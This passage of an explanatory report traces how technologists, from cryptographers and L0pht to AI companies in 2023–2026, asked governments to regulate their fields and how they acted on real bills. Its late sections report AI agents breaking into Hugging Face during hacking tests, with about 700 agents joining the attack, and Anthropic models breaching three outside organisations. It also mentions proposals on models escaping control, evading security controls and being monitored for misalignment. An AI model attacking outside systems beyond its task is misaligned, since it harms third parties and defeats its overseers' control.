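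In 1976 the NIH refused to fund dangerous work, but this method may be less effective now. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that things could be kept under control in 1975 because only a tiny number of people worked with recombinant DNA. The tools have since become cheap and widely available. However, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria have an advantage that Berg's group lacked, because they did so years before anybody was likely to be able to create them.

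## What have the builders of the internet asked of governments?

Fadi Chehadé, a former head of ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's names and addresses, thinks AI scientists should write the rules for their own field. He cites Asilomar, nuclear arms control and the internet as evidence that this works. In *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* (2024), he credits inventors led by Vint Cerf with shaping the "guardrails and protocols that made the Internet thrive". Under his plan, scientists would agree on a framework, companies would adopt it voluntarily, and governments would step in only when necessary.

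Protocols differ from guardrails, though. In the 1970s Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the protocols known as TCP/IP, which set out how computers split messages into packets, address them and put them back together. A computer that doesn't follow TCP/IP cannot exchange data with the others, so manufacturers adopt it out of self-interest. No inspector checks that they do, and nobody can lose a license. Engineers agree on many later standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open body whose specifications anyone may use or ignore. This is a mild form of self-governance. The US government helped mainly as a funder and customer. Cerf worked for the Defense Department's research agency, and the department ordered the computers on its own network to switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983.

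Guardrails are meant to prevent harm, and the early protocols did little of that. For example, they couldn't verify who had sent a packet. Chehadé's nuclear example doesn't fit his plan either, since Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946 without waiting to see whether companies would act responsibly.

John Perry Barlow took the opposite position, that governments should stay out altogether. Quartz's *The stirring, prescient, amazingly naive Declaration of Independence of Cyberspace* describes him as a former Wyoming rancher and Grateful Dead lyricist. He had co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. On 8 February 1996 President Bill Clinton signed a telecommunications law that made it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. That day, in Davos, Barlow wrote *A Declaration of the Independence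 of Cyberspace* (1996), in which he told governments, "You have no sovereignty where we gather." He wrote that internet users would identify any real wrongs there and deal with them by their own means.

Barlow did not say what those means were. He had told the government to leave internet users alone. In 1997 one of its branches, the Supreme Court, struck down the indecency rules and so gave users the freedom he had declared.

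### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Long before Barlow's declaration, some computer scientists negotiated with the government over their own research. In the 1970s, university researchers began publishing powerful new methods of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can recover it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, worried that foreign governments might adopt codes it could not break, or notice weaknesses in the ones they already used.

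In 1977 an engineering society received a letter warning that papers at its coming symposium might break arms export law. The writer gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. Wallerstein (1982) recounts in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the society held the symposium anyway, and that professors presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them in any court case. The NSA's director denied any attempt at suppression, and a Senate committee found that the employee had acted on his own.

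George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and his university applied for a patent on it. Six months later the Patent Office told him that he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked to anyone but federal agents. The office gave no reason or end date for the order and did not explain how to appeal. It withdrew the order in June 1978, after protests.

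In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered making researchers submit every paper on cryptography to the agency before publication, but rejected the idea. They had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

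The group recommended that the NSA invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency could ask for changes, deletions or a delay, and would explain its reasons as fully as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. The author could still publish, whatever the committee decided.

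Davida was the only member to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge useful in a working code. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. It still worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough would slip through. Conditions favored the scheme, Wallerstein points out, because only a few dozen researchers worked in the field and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences review concluded that relying on secrecy would chill research and in the end weaken American security, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

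No law requiring review followed, but Davida was partly right. In the 1990s officials told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export license to publish an encryption program, and he had to sue.

This case resembles the physicists' censorship of 1940 because the group discussed rules for its members' own field. But the physicists acted because they feared a German bomb, whereas the cryptographers were responding to pressure from an agency. The cryptographers wanted to be able to publish, and they proposed giving the government as little power as they thought it would accept.

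### Seven hackers ask for liability

On 19 May 1998, seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs under names such as Mudge and Space Rogue. Congress had already held narrower hearings on cybersecurity, according to the National Security Archive (2019), though people often call this one the first. The hackers claimed they could make the internet unusable for the whole country within 30 minutes. CBS News reported that internet security experts thought some of the group's claims might be exaggerated.

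Two hackers, Mudge and Space Rogue, explained to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs why software was insecure (*Weak Computer Security in Government*, 1998). Mudge said it was cheaper and easier to sell insecure software, and that the sellers had no liability when it failed. Space Rogue said Volkswagen had found a possible fault in three new Beetles and written to all 8,500 buyers, but a software company that knew of three successful attacks on its product would not call every customer.

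Mudge also described a problem that no company could solve alone. The companies that carried traffic between cities could block the attack the group had in mind by inspecting packets as they passed. But inspection would delay each packet very slightly, and a competitor that skipped it could offer faster service, so the companies stayed vulnerable. A rule that bound all of them might have helped each of them, and unlike TCP/IP, it would have been a guardrail.

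L0pht's members asked the senators to hold software companies liable when their products failed. Stefan Von Neumann, one of the seven members, wanted independent reviewers to examine software companies, utilities and internet providers. The group also wanted looser export controls on encryption, because the controls discouraged companies from putting encryption in their products.

The burden of these rules would have fallen mostly on others, above all Microsoft, whose password system the group had publicly broken. L0pht's members also stood to gain, because a company that customers could sue would have more reason to hire consultants. They all had day jobs but took consulting work when money ran short, and in 2000 the group merged into a security consulting firm. This interest doesn't make their argument wrong, since people who find software flaws for a living are also the people who know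 how common those flaws are.

Senator John Glenn doubted that Congress could do what they asked. He said computer buyers would differ in what they wanted, just as some car buyers want a Model T and others want something heavier and safer. Weld Pond, another member, replied that no company was really assuring buyers that its software was secure. Space Rogue added that a buyer can see how thick a car's bulletproof glass is but cannot check a program that way.

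Congress did not pass a general liability law for software. In March 2000 the committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, said that federal systems were "riddled with vulnerabilities" (Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, *Thompson/Lieberman Say Management, Accountability Must Be Enforced*, 2000), the same words he had used at the 1998 hearing. The government relaxed its encryption export rules that year, though mainly because the software industry had lobbied for it. A 2024 European Union directive comes closer to what L0pht wanted. It extends product liability to software, and member states must apply it from December 2026.

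### The pioneers and the access providers

Cerf did eventually ask for government oversight. In October 2009, he, Stephen Crocker, David Reed and other early internet engineers signed *Internet Pioneers Speak Out on Net Neutrality*, a letter to the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission. The letter supported his plan to write rules for net neutrality, the principle that the companies connecting people to the internet should treat all lawful traffic alike. Google, Amazon and Facebook had sent him a similar letter a day earlier, and the same advocacy group backed both letters, according to CRN's *Vint Cerf, Other Web Pioneers Throw Support Behind Net Neutrality Fight*.

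The FCC adopted its strongest net neutrality rules in 2015. Bach explains in *Steve Wozniak, Vint Cerf and Friends Tell the FCC* (2017) that the rules stopped providers such as AT&T and Comcast from blocking websites or giving some of them priority in return for payment. Two years later a new chairman, Ajit Pai, proposed to repeal them. Vint Cerf, World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and 18 others then signed *Internet Pioneers and Leaders Tell the FCC* (2017), asking four members of Congress to urge Pai to cancel the vote on repeal.

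In 2017, a group of internet pioneers argued that the FCC's proposal to repeal net neutrality rules misunderstood how the internet works. More than 200 engineers had explained the errors in a 43-page comment that July, but the commission had not corrected them. The pioneers also complained that the FCC had held no public meeting on the proposal and could not have properly considered the 23 million comments it received, some of which bots had posted under dead people's names.

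Two of the signatories had been in dispute with the government 40 years earlier. The research that the NSA employee warned against in 1977 included Martin Hellman's, and in 1980 the agency objected to a research proposal by Ronald Rivest. The NSA had wanted to control what they published, whereas the FCC's rules restrained others, so signing did not necessarily mean that their principles had changed.

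The rules would have bound the access providers and not the companies that ran websites, some of which had an obvious stake. Google would be among those paying if Comcast could charge for a fast lane, and VentureBeat identified Cerf as Google's internet evangelist. The chair of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also signed. But many of the other signers were academics or retired engineers without much money at stake, and they had a plausible fear that a new website could not afford the treatment an established one got.

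The signatories knew more than the FCC about how networks carry traffic. They had less authority on the economic questions of whether providers would profit from blocking websites and whether the rules would discourage providers from building faster networks, as the providers claimed.

The FCC repealed the rules on 14 December 2017, three days after the letter became public. It restored them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court struck them down on 2 January 2025. As the Congressional Research Service's *No More Deference* (2025) explains, the 1934 Communications Act gives the commission broad powers over "telecommunications services" but few over "information services". For years courts had let the FCC decide which category internet access belonged to. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to interpret such laws for themselves, and the appeals court then classified internet access as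 an information service. Hoover had lost his power over radio stations in much the same way, because he relied on an old law that Congress had written for a different technology. California, Washington and New York have their own net neutrality rules, so the pioneers got part of what they wanted from state governments.

### Berners-Lee and the Contract for the Web

Three months after the FCC's repeal, Berners-Lee turned to the large platforms in an open letter marking the web's 29th birthday, *The web is under threat. Join us and fight for it* (2018). He was worried about people using the web to spread conspiracy theories, stir up social tensions through fake accounts and steal personal data, according to Meyer's *Why the Web Needs More Regulation, Not Less* (2018). The platforms were trying to fix these problems, he wrote, but were companies "built to maximize profit more than to maximize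 social good". He also wrote that a few of them had become dominant and kept their position by buying start-ups and hiring the best people (quoted in Axios, *Internet's inventor*, 2018).

Tim Berners-Lee's request was cautious. He wrote in 2018 that "a legal or regulatory framework that accounts for social objectives" might help, without specifying a law or an agency. He did not run a large platform, so the rules would have applied to Facebook and Google. He did have a small commercial interest. Later that year he announced Inrupt, a company built around software that lets people keep their data in their own stores and decide who can use it. Rules that forced platforms to hand over users' data would have helped Inrupt, but this interest explains little of his request, since he had given the web away free instead of patenting it.

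In November 2018 Tim Berners-Lee's foundation announced a Contract for the Web, and Google and Facebook signed its principles. Fortune (2018) observed that both companies had good reason to want more people online, since this would enlarge their markets. The full text, published a year later with the support of more than 160 organizations, has nine principles, three each for governments, companies and individuals, as Computerworld reported. Some of the targets for governments are precise. For instance, the Contract for the Web (2019) asks them to ensure that a gigabyte of mobile data costs no more than 2 percent of average monthly income by 2025.

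The contract was not legally binding, so a company that signed it and then misused its customers' data would break only a promise. That made signing easy for firms that Berners-Lee had just criticized for their power. The Internet Hall of Fame's *A New Contract for the Web* (2020) lists EFF, Barlow's organization, as a supporter too. The contract led to no particular law, and the foundation closed in 2024.

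### Microsoft asks for a law on its own product

Microsoft was selling facial recognition software when its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress in July 2018 to regulate the technology. A few weeks earlier, the company's contract with the US immigration enforcement agency had caused an outcry, although Microsoft said the contract did not involve facial recognition. In December Smith proposed a law and warned of a commercial "race to the bottom", in which a company that turned down dangerous uses would lose the business to one that accepted them. Mudge had described the same problem in the case of packets. Smith later said that Microsoft had refused to sell its software to a California police department because the software made more mistakes with women and people of color.

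A modest law would also have suited Microsoft. The company had announced principles for its own use of facial recognition that resembled the rules it proposed, so complying would require few changes. Some cities were considering outright bans, and in May 2019 San Francisco barred its own agencies from using the technology.

Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters, passed a law in March 2020 regulating public agencies' use of facial recognition. Its main sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, was a program manager at Microsoft at the time, and the company lobbied for the bill. Agencies have to give notice and publish a report before they use the technology. A trained person has to review decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether they get a job or a loan. Police generally need a warrant to track somebody with it. Companies that sell the software to agencies have to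 let outsiders test it for accuracy and bias.

Smith praised the law as a breakthrough. The American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch had opposed it because it let agencies use the technology if they followed the procedures. The branch wanted a moratorium instead. The law also did not cover private businesses, such as shops that scan their customers' faces. Microsoft therefore accepted a testing duty for itself, but its government customers had to do most of the work of complying.

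Microsoft did give up some sales. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, it said it would not sell facial recognition to American police departments until there was a national law governing the technology. IBM and Amazon had announced their own restrictions that week, so Microsoft was in part following its competitors. Three years later, it supported licenses for the most capable AI models.

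### Facebook's four rules

In March 2019, Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, wrote in The Washington Post that governments should set standards on harmful content, political advertising, privacy and data portability (users' ability to move their data from one service to another). One reason he gave was that Facebook had too much power over speech and should not make so many important decisions alone.

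Zuckerberg's request came a year after reporters revealed that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. The Federal Trade Commission was investigating Facebook, and it fined the company $5 billion that July. Zuckerberg was asking for regulation that would apply to Facebook, but such regulation was already likely. A common standard would have shifted some of the blame for unpopular decisions to governments and spared Facebook from having to follow different laws in different countries.

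American law generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. At a House hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg made a more specific proposal than he had before, suggesting that large platforms should keep this protection only if they could show that they had adequate systems for finding and removing unlawful material. Facebook already employed thousands of people to do this. He said that smaller platforms should not face the same standard, but critics pointed out that any such rule would be easiest for Facebook to meet.

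The company resisted rules that threatened its business. It spent nearly $20 million on federal lobbying in 2020 and funded an advocacy group that campaigned against bills to limit the power of large technology companies. One of those bills, which would have stopped the biggest platforms from favoring their own products, never reached a vote in the full Senate. By the end of 2022, Congress had passed none of the four sets of rules Zuckerberg had asked for.

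The European Union adopted laws on harmful content and data portability that year. In April 2025 it fined the company, by then called Meta, €200 million for making users either accept personalized advertising or pay a fee. Meta's head of global affairs accused the EU of trying to handicap successful American businesses. Zuckerberg probably meant what he asked for, but he had not asked for regulation of how his company made its money.

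### A bill that Bankman-Fried supported

Sam Bankman-Fried ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. In 2022 he supported the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, a Senate bill that would have made the Commodity Futures Trading Commission the main regulator of much cryptocurrency trading. He testified before Congress that clear federal rules would protect customers, and he gave large sums to politicians in both parties.

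FTX already owned an exchange registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and many people in the industry thought that commission would be more lenient than its rival, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Other cryptocurrency developers accused Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's chief executive, of backing a bill that would benefit FTX and cripple decentralized finance, software that lets people trade without a company in the middle.

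After FTX collapsed in November 2022, customers learned that Bankman-Fried had used billions of dollars of their deposits to cover his trading firm's losses and to pay for investments and political donations. The bill he supported would have required exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, but it expired without a vote in the full Senate. When Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, asked him the month FTX collapsed whether his talk of good regulation had been public relations, he answered "yeah just PR". A jury convicted him of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

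The bill could still have been a good one even though Sam Bankman-Fried, who supported it, was dishonest. Keeping customers' money separate from a firm's own is an old and sensible rule in finance. But most of the missing money belonged to customers of FTX's exchange in the Bahamas, which an American law might not have reached. Bankman-Fried could support the bill at little risk because Congress had not passed it, and his support made him look trustworthy to the people who might have investigated him.

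### Is the internet as close a precedent as atomic energy?

The internet is a weaker precedent than atomic energy for oversight of a dangerous technology. The atomic scientists wanted public bodies to control atomic energy, including research the scientists would have liked to do, because they expected a catastrophe otherwise. Cerf and his colleagues never proposed that engineers should need permission to release a new protocol. They asked the government only to restrain the companies that sold access to their network. The cryptographers discussed limits on their own work but made sure the limits were voluntary.

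Microsoft's case most resembles the AI companies' requests, because Microsoft asked for legal limits on something it was selling and said that competition prevented it from being careful alone. The atomic scientists had no product and no competitors, so Microsoft in Washington State and Facebook in Congress are better guides than Szilard or Franck to how a company acts once lawmakers start to draft the rules it asked for.

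## What have AI developers asked for since 2023, and how have they acted on actual bills?

The request that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman made to the Senate in May 2023 was more specific than anything Mark Zuckerberg had asked for. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what rules they would make, Altman listed three. A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the license. Models would have to meet safety standards, including tests for dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and escaping onto other computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit each model against those standards.

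Altman's written testimony asked more loosely for "licensing or registration requirements", and registration would not have let the agency refuse a model. He was also unsure where to set the threshold. He said the computing power used in training would be the easiest measure, but he would rather define the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

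Christina Montgomery of IBM had reservations about a new agency, since existing regulators could handle AI in their own fields. She wanted the strictest rules where AI could do the most harm, and wanted companies to tell people when they were dealing with a machine. Gary Marcus went further than Altman, proposing a safety review before any wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency that could recall models already in use.

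Six days after the hearing, Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect the most advanced projects, require audits and restrict how companies deployed their systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot restrict anybody, so they were asking for much stronger international control than the comparison suggests. They also suggested that governments might agree to limit the annual growth in frontier AI capabilities.

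Microsoft published its proposal the same week. Brad Smith, who had asked for a facial recognition law five years earlier, now wanted the government to license developers of highly capable models and operators of the data centers that ran them. Microsoft owned such data centers, so it would have needed a license itself. Google disagreed, telling the Commerce Department in June 2023 that existing agencies should regulate AI, with technical help from a central office. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive.

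Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, asked governments for more than the companies did. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter that asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Hinton, who was about to leave Google, did not sign. That October, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which both men co-wrote, called for registration of frontier models, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It also said governments should be ready to license exceptionally capable future models and to halt their development. In October 2025 both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it.

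### The European law and the first California bill

OpenAI was already lobbying on the European Union's proposed AI Act in 2022, before Altman testified to the Senate. It told European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as "high-risk", the category that would face the law's heaviest duties, according to documents that Time published in June 2023. OpenAI argued that the risk depended on what customers did with a model, as did IBM. The argument is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal to license models for their capabilities, whatever customers did with them. A week after the Senate hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

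In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral also campaigned against binding rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position. The European Union put duties on the makers of such models anyway, and in 2025 it published a code of practice that companies could sign to show they complied. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the law, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

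Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. That October, President Joe Biden ordered developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and to share their safety test results. This form of registration was the closest the federal government came to what Altman had asked for. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

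California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, was the first serious American test of whether AI developers would support the kind of regulation they had asked for. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The bill would have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and the attorney general could have sued them. It did not require a license, so on that point it was less strict than what OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed in 2023.

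OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill written by state senator Scott Wiener. In August 2024 its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any particular provision, and that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Although there is a good case for leaving national security risks to Congress, the federal bills that OpenAI endorsed that summer would not have required it to submit a model to anyone. They mostly supported research, education and a government institute for testing models.

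Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021, offered in July 2024 to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected to a proposed state office for frontier models and to letting the state punish poor precautions before any harm had happened. Legislators dropped the office and mostly limited penalties to cases in which a model had done harm or posed an imminent threat. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without quite endorsing it. Anthropic had helped to weaken the bill's enforcement, but it also gave the bill more help than OpenAI did.

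Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded to promote open models. Musk supported it, although xAI would have had to comply. Hinton, Bengio and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading AI companies also supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost and did not account for how people used them. A month later Anthropic wrote that governments should act on AI within eighteen months.

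### Altman changes his mind about approval

By March 2025 Donald Trump had returned to the White House, and a Chinese company, DeepSeek, had released a model close to the best American ones. That month OpenAI asked his administration for a federal framework that would preempt state AI laws and rely on voluntary cooperation with the government. On 8 May Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership.

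Altman had proposed almost exactly that two years before. He still said he wanted some federal rules, provided they were light, and he may really have become more worried about China. But in 2023 he had told senators that licensing was meant for future models because existing ones did not need it. The models of 2025 were far more capable, so by his own reasoning the case for licensing had become stronger.

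The companies split more clearly over preemption. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to keep the ban. Amodei opposed it in The New York Times as too blunt and asked Congress for a national transparency law. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December Trump issued an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states whose laws he considered "onerous".

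xAI went to court itself. It sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and so did the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a milder one based on notifying people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Musk had supported SB 1047, so he was evidently not against every state rule.

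Wiener had meanwhile introduced a new bill, SB 53, which mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI originally opposed SB 53.

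OpenAI's conduct toward the bill's supporters also drew criticism. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small advocacy group that had worked on SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had served him at home with a subpoena from the company. OpenAI sought his private messages about the bill. It said the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Musk, and that it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics.

### Money for candidates

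In August 2025 a group called Leading the Future announced that it had more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wanted one national standard for AI, and the first candidate it tried to defeat was Alex Bores, who had sponsored a frontier safety law in the New York legislature. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, but he was funding the campaign against Bores while the company said it favored sensible regulation.

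Meta set up its own political groups that summer and autumn, and planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on state candidates who opposed strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Not all of its lobbying was about safety; in California, it had spent at least $90,000 in a year lobbying for policies that would make it easier to build data centers.

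### What came before the requests of September 2026

In June 2026, Amodei went further and called for the government to be able to block unsafe models. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, published the same month, would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The rules would apply to Anthropic itself but not to a university or a small start-up.

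Anthropic had recently experienced how the government could already block models and restrict developers without any law on AI safety. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export controls forced the company to cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Four months earlier, it had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts.

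In July employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, and it would stop states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft, which a safety group had criticized for doing too little about advanced AI.

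By then OpenAI had had a serious accident. In mid-July, during a test of their hacking skills, its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, counted about 700 agents that joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Early in September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

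On 9 September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules before it adjourned in December. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that AI-accelerated AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as quoted in NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. The company wanted the following, by Stanciuc's account:

- common protocols for testing models and having outsiders assess them
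- stronger cybersecurity requirements and clear rules for reporting incidents
- mandatory monitoring for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend
- prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls
- mandatory "gates" before deployment, at which developers evaluate a model's alignment

Of these items, the gates are the closest to the license Altman proposed in 2023 and the furthest from his 2025 testimony. How close they are to a license depends on who decides whether a model has passed. The gates would only require testing if OpenAI could evaluate its own model and declare that it had passed, but they would be the kind of prior approval Altman had called disastrous if a public body had to agree.

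OpenAI said the rules should depend on what models can do and apply only to the few companies building the most powerful ones. It did not want Congress to use the rules against open models, which anybody can download and adapt. It also endorsed four California bills, on independent evaluation, standards for auditors, screening for biological threats and protection for children who use chatbots. According to NDTV, OpenAI had lobbied against some of these bills, and it admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of them. Newsom had signed two of the bills the day before, so OpenAI's endorsement came too late to help those two pass.

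The Hugging Face attack probably explains much of OpenAI's change, though it was not the only pressure. California was about to adopt new rules whether or not the company supported them, and a bipartisan bill was pending in the House. OpenAI now praised "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard and Congress later adopts it. A year earlier it had wanted Congress to override the states. It had also pushed to toughen SB 53. Anthropic's change is harder to attribute to the summer's accidents, because Amodei made his request in June, before either company had disclosed them.

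### Two steps toward slowing down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, set out three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek an agreement with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon did the same, but the other two steps depended on governments.

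On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* returned to the international question and proposed a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, along with common measurements and ways of reporting incidents. This looks more modest than the inspecting authority of 2023, and it is easier to imagine Washington and Beijing accepting it.

*Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), carried by ABC News, reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes promises of internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Nobody can enforce the accord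 in court, as NDTV Profit pointed out in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

The accord was therefore self-governance, even though a president signed it. Less than three weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that voluntary commitments were no longer enough. OpenAI could sign without contradicting itself, since a company can accept a weak arrangement while asking for a stronger one. But the accord gave Trump something to show voters in place of a law, and it let Meta, which had fought rules in California and Europe, look cooperative without accepting any legal duty.

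### Anthropic writes a bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written and had been circulating to lawmakers. Readers could compare its provisions with the company's speeches.

The draft would require frontier developers to test their models, publish safety plans and transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would review each company periodically. Companies could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell the department.

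The power to block a model was narrow. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could shut the model down, and no other agency could suspend a model.

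If an evaluator found that a new model gave amateurs useful help in making a dangerous virus, most people would want its release delayed while the company fixed the problem, even without evidence that anyone was about to make one. Under the draft, officials would first have had to convince a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's position on this had been consistent since its 2024 negotiations over SB 1047, when it also wanted the state to wait until harm had occurred or was imminent.

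Under the bill, the testing and reporting duties would still have applied to a model that threatened only a few lives, though nobody could have ordered it off the market. Mother Jones therefore went too far in writing that the government could not regulate such a model. Hashim (2026) made a more serious complaint in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, arguing that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than before to stop a dangerous release. The events of June partly support him, since officials had forced two models offline without first going to a judge. But a company might fairly want a court to check an administration that had already punished it once.

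The draft would also have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. In June Anthropic had said that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls this a contradiction. The two positions conflict only if the draft was not a strong federal law, which is what critics argued. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had done, but agreed that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

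Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Within four days, Anthropic said it would revise the draft. Gold (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the company long seen as the safety-minded developer was now on the defensive. OpenAI's September list had been vague enough to avoid such a fight, since it did not specify how dangerous a model would have to be before somebody could stop it, or who would decide.

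### After the midterm elections

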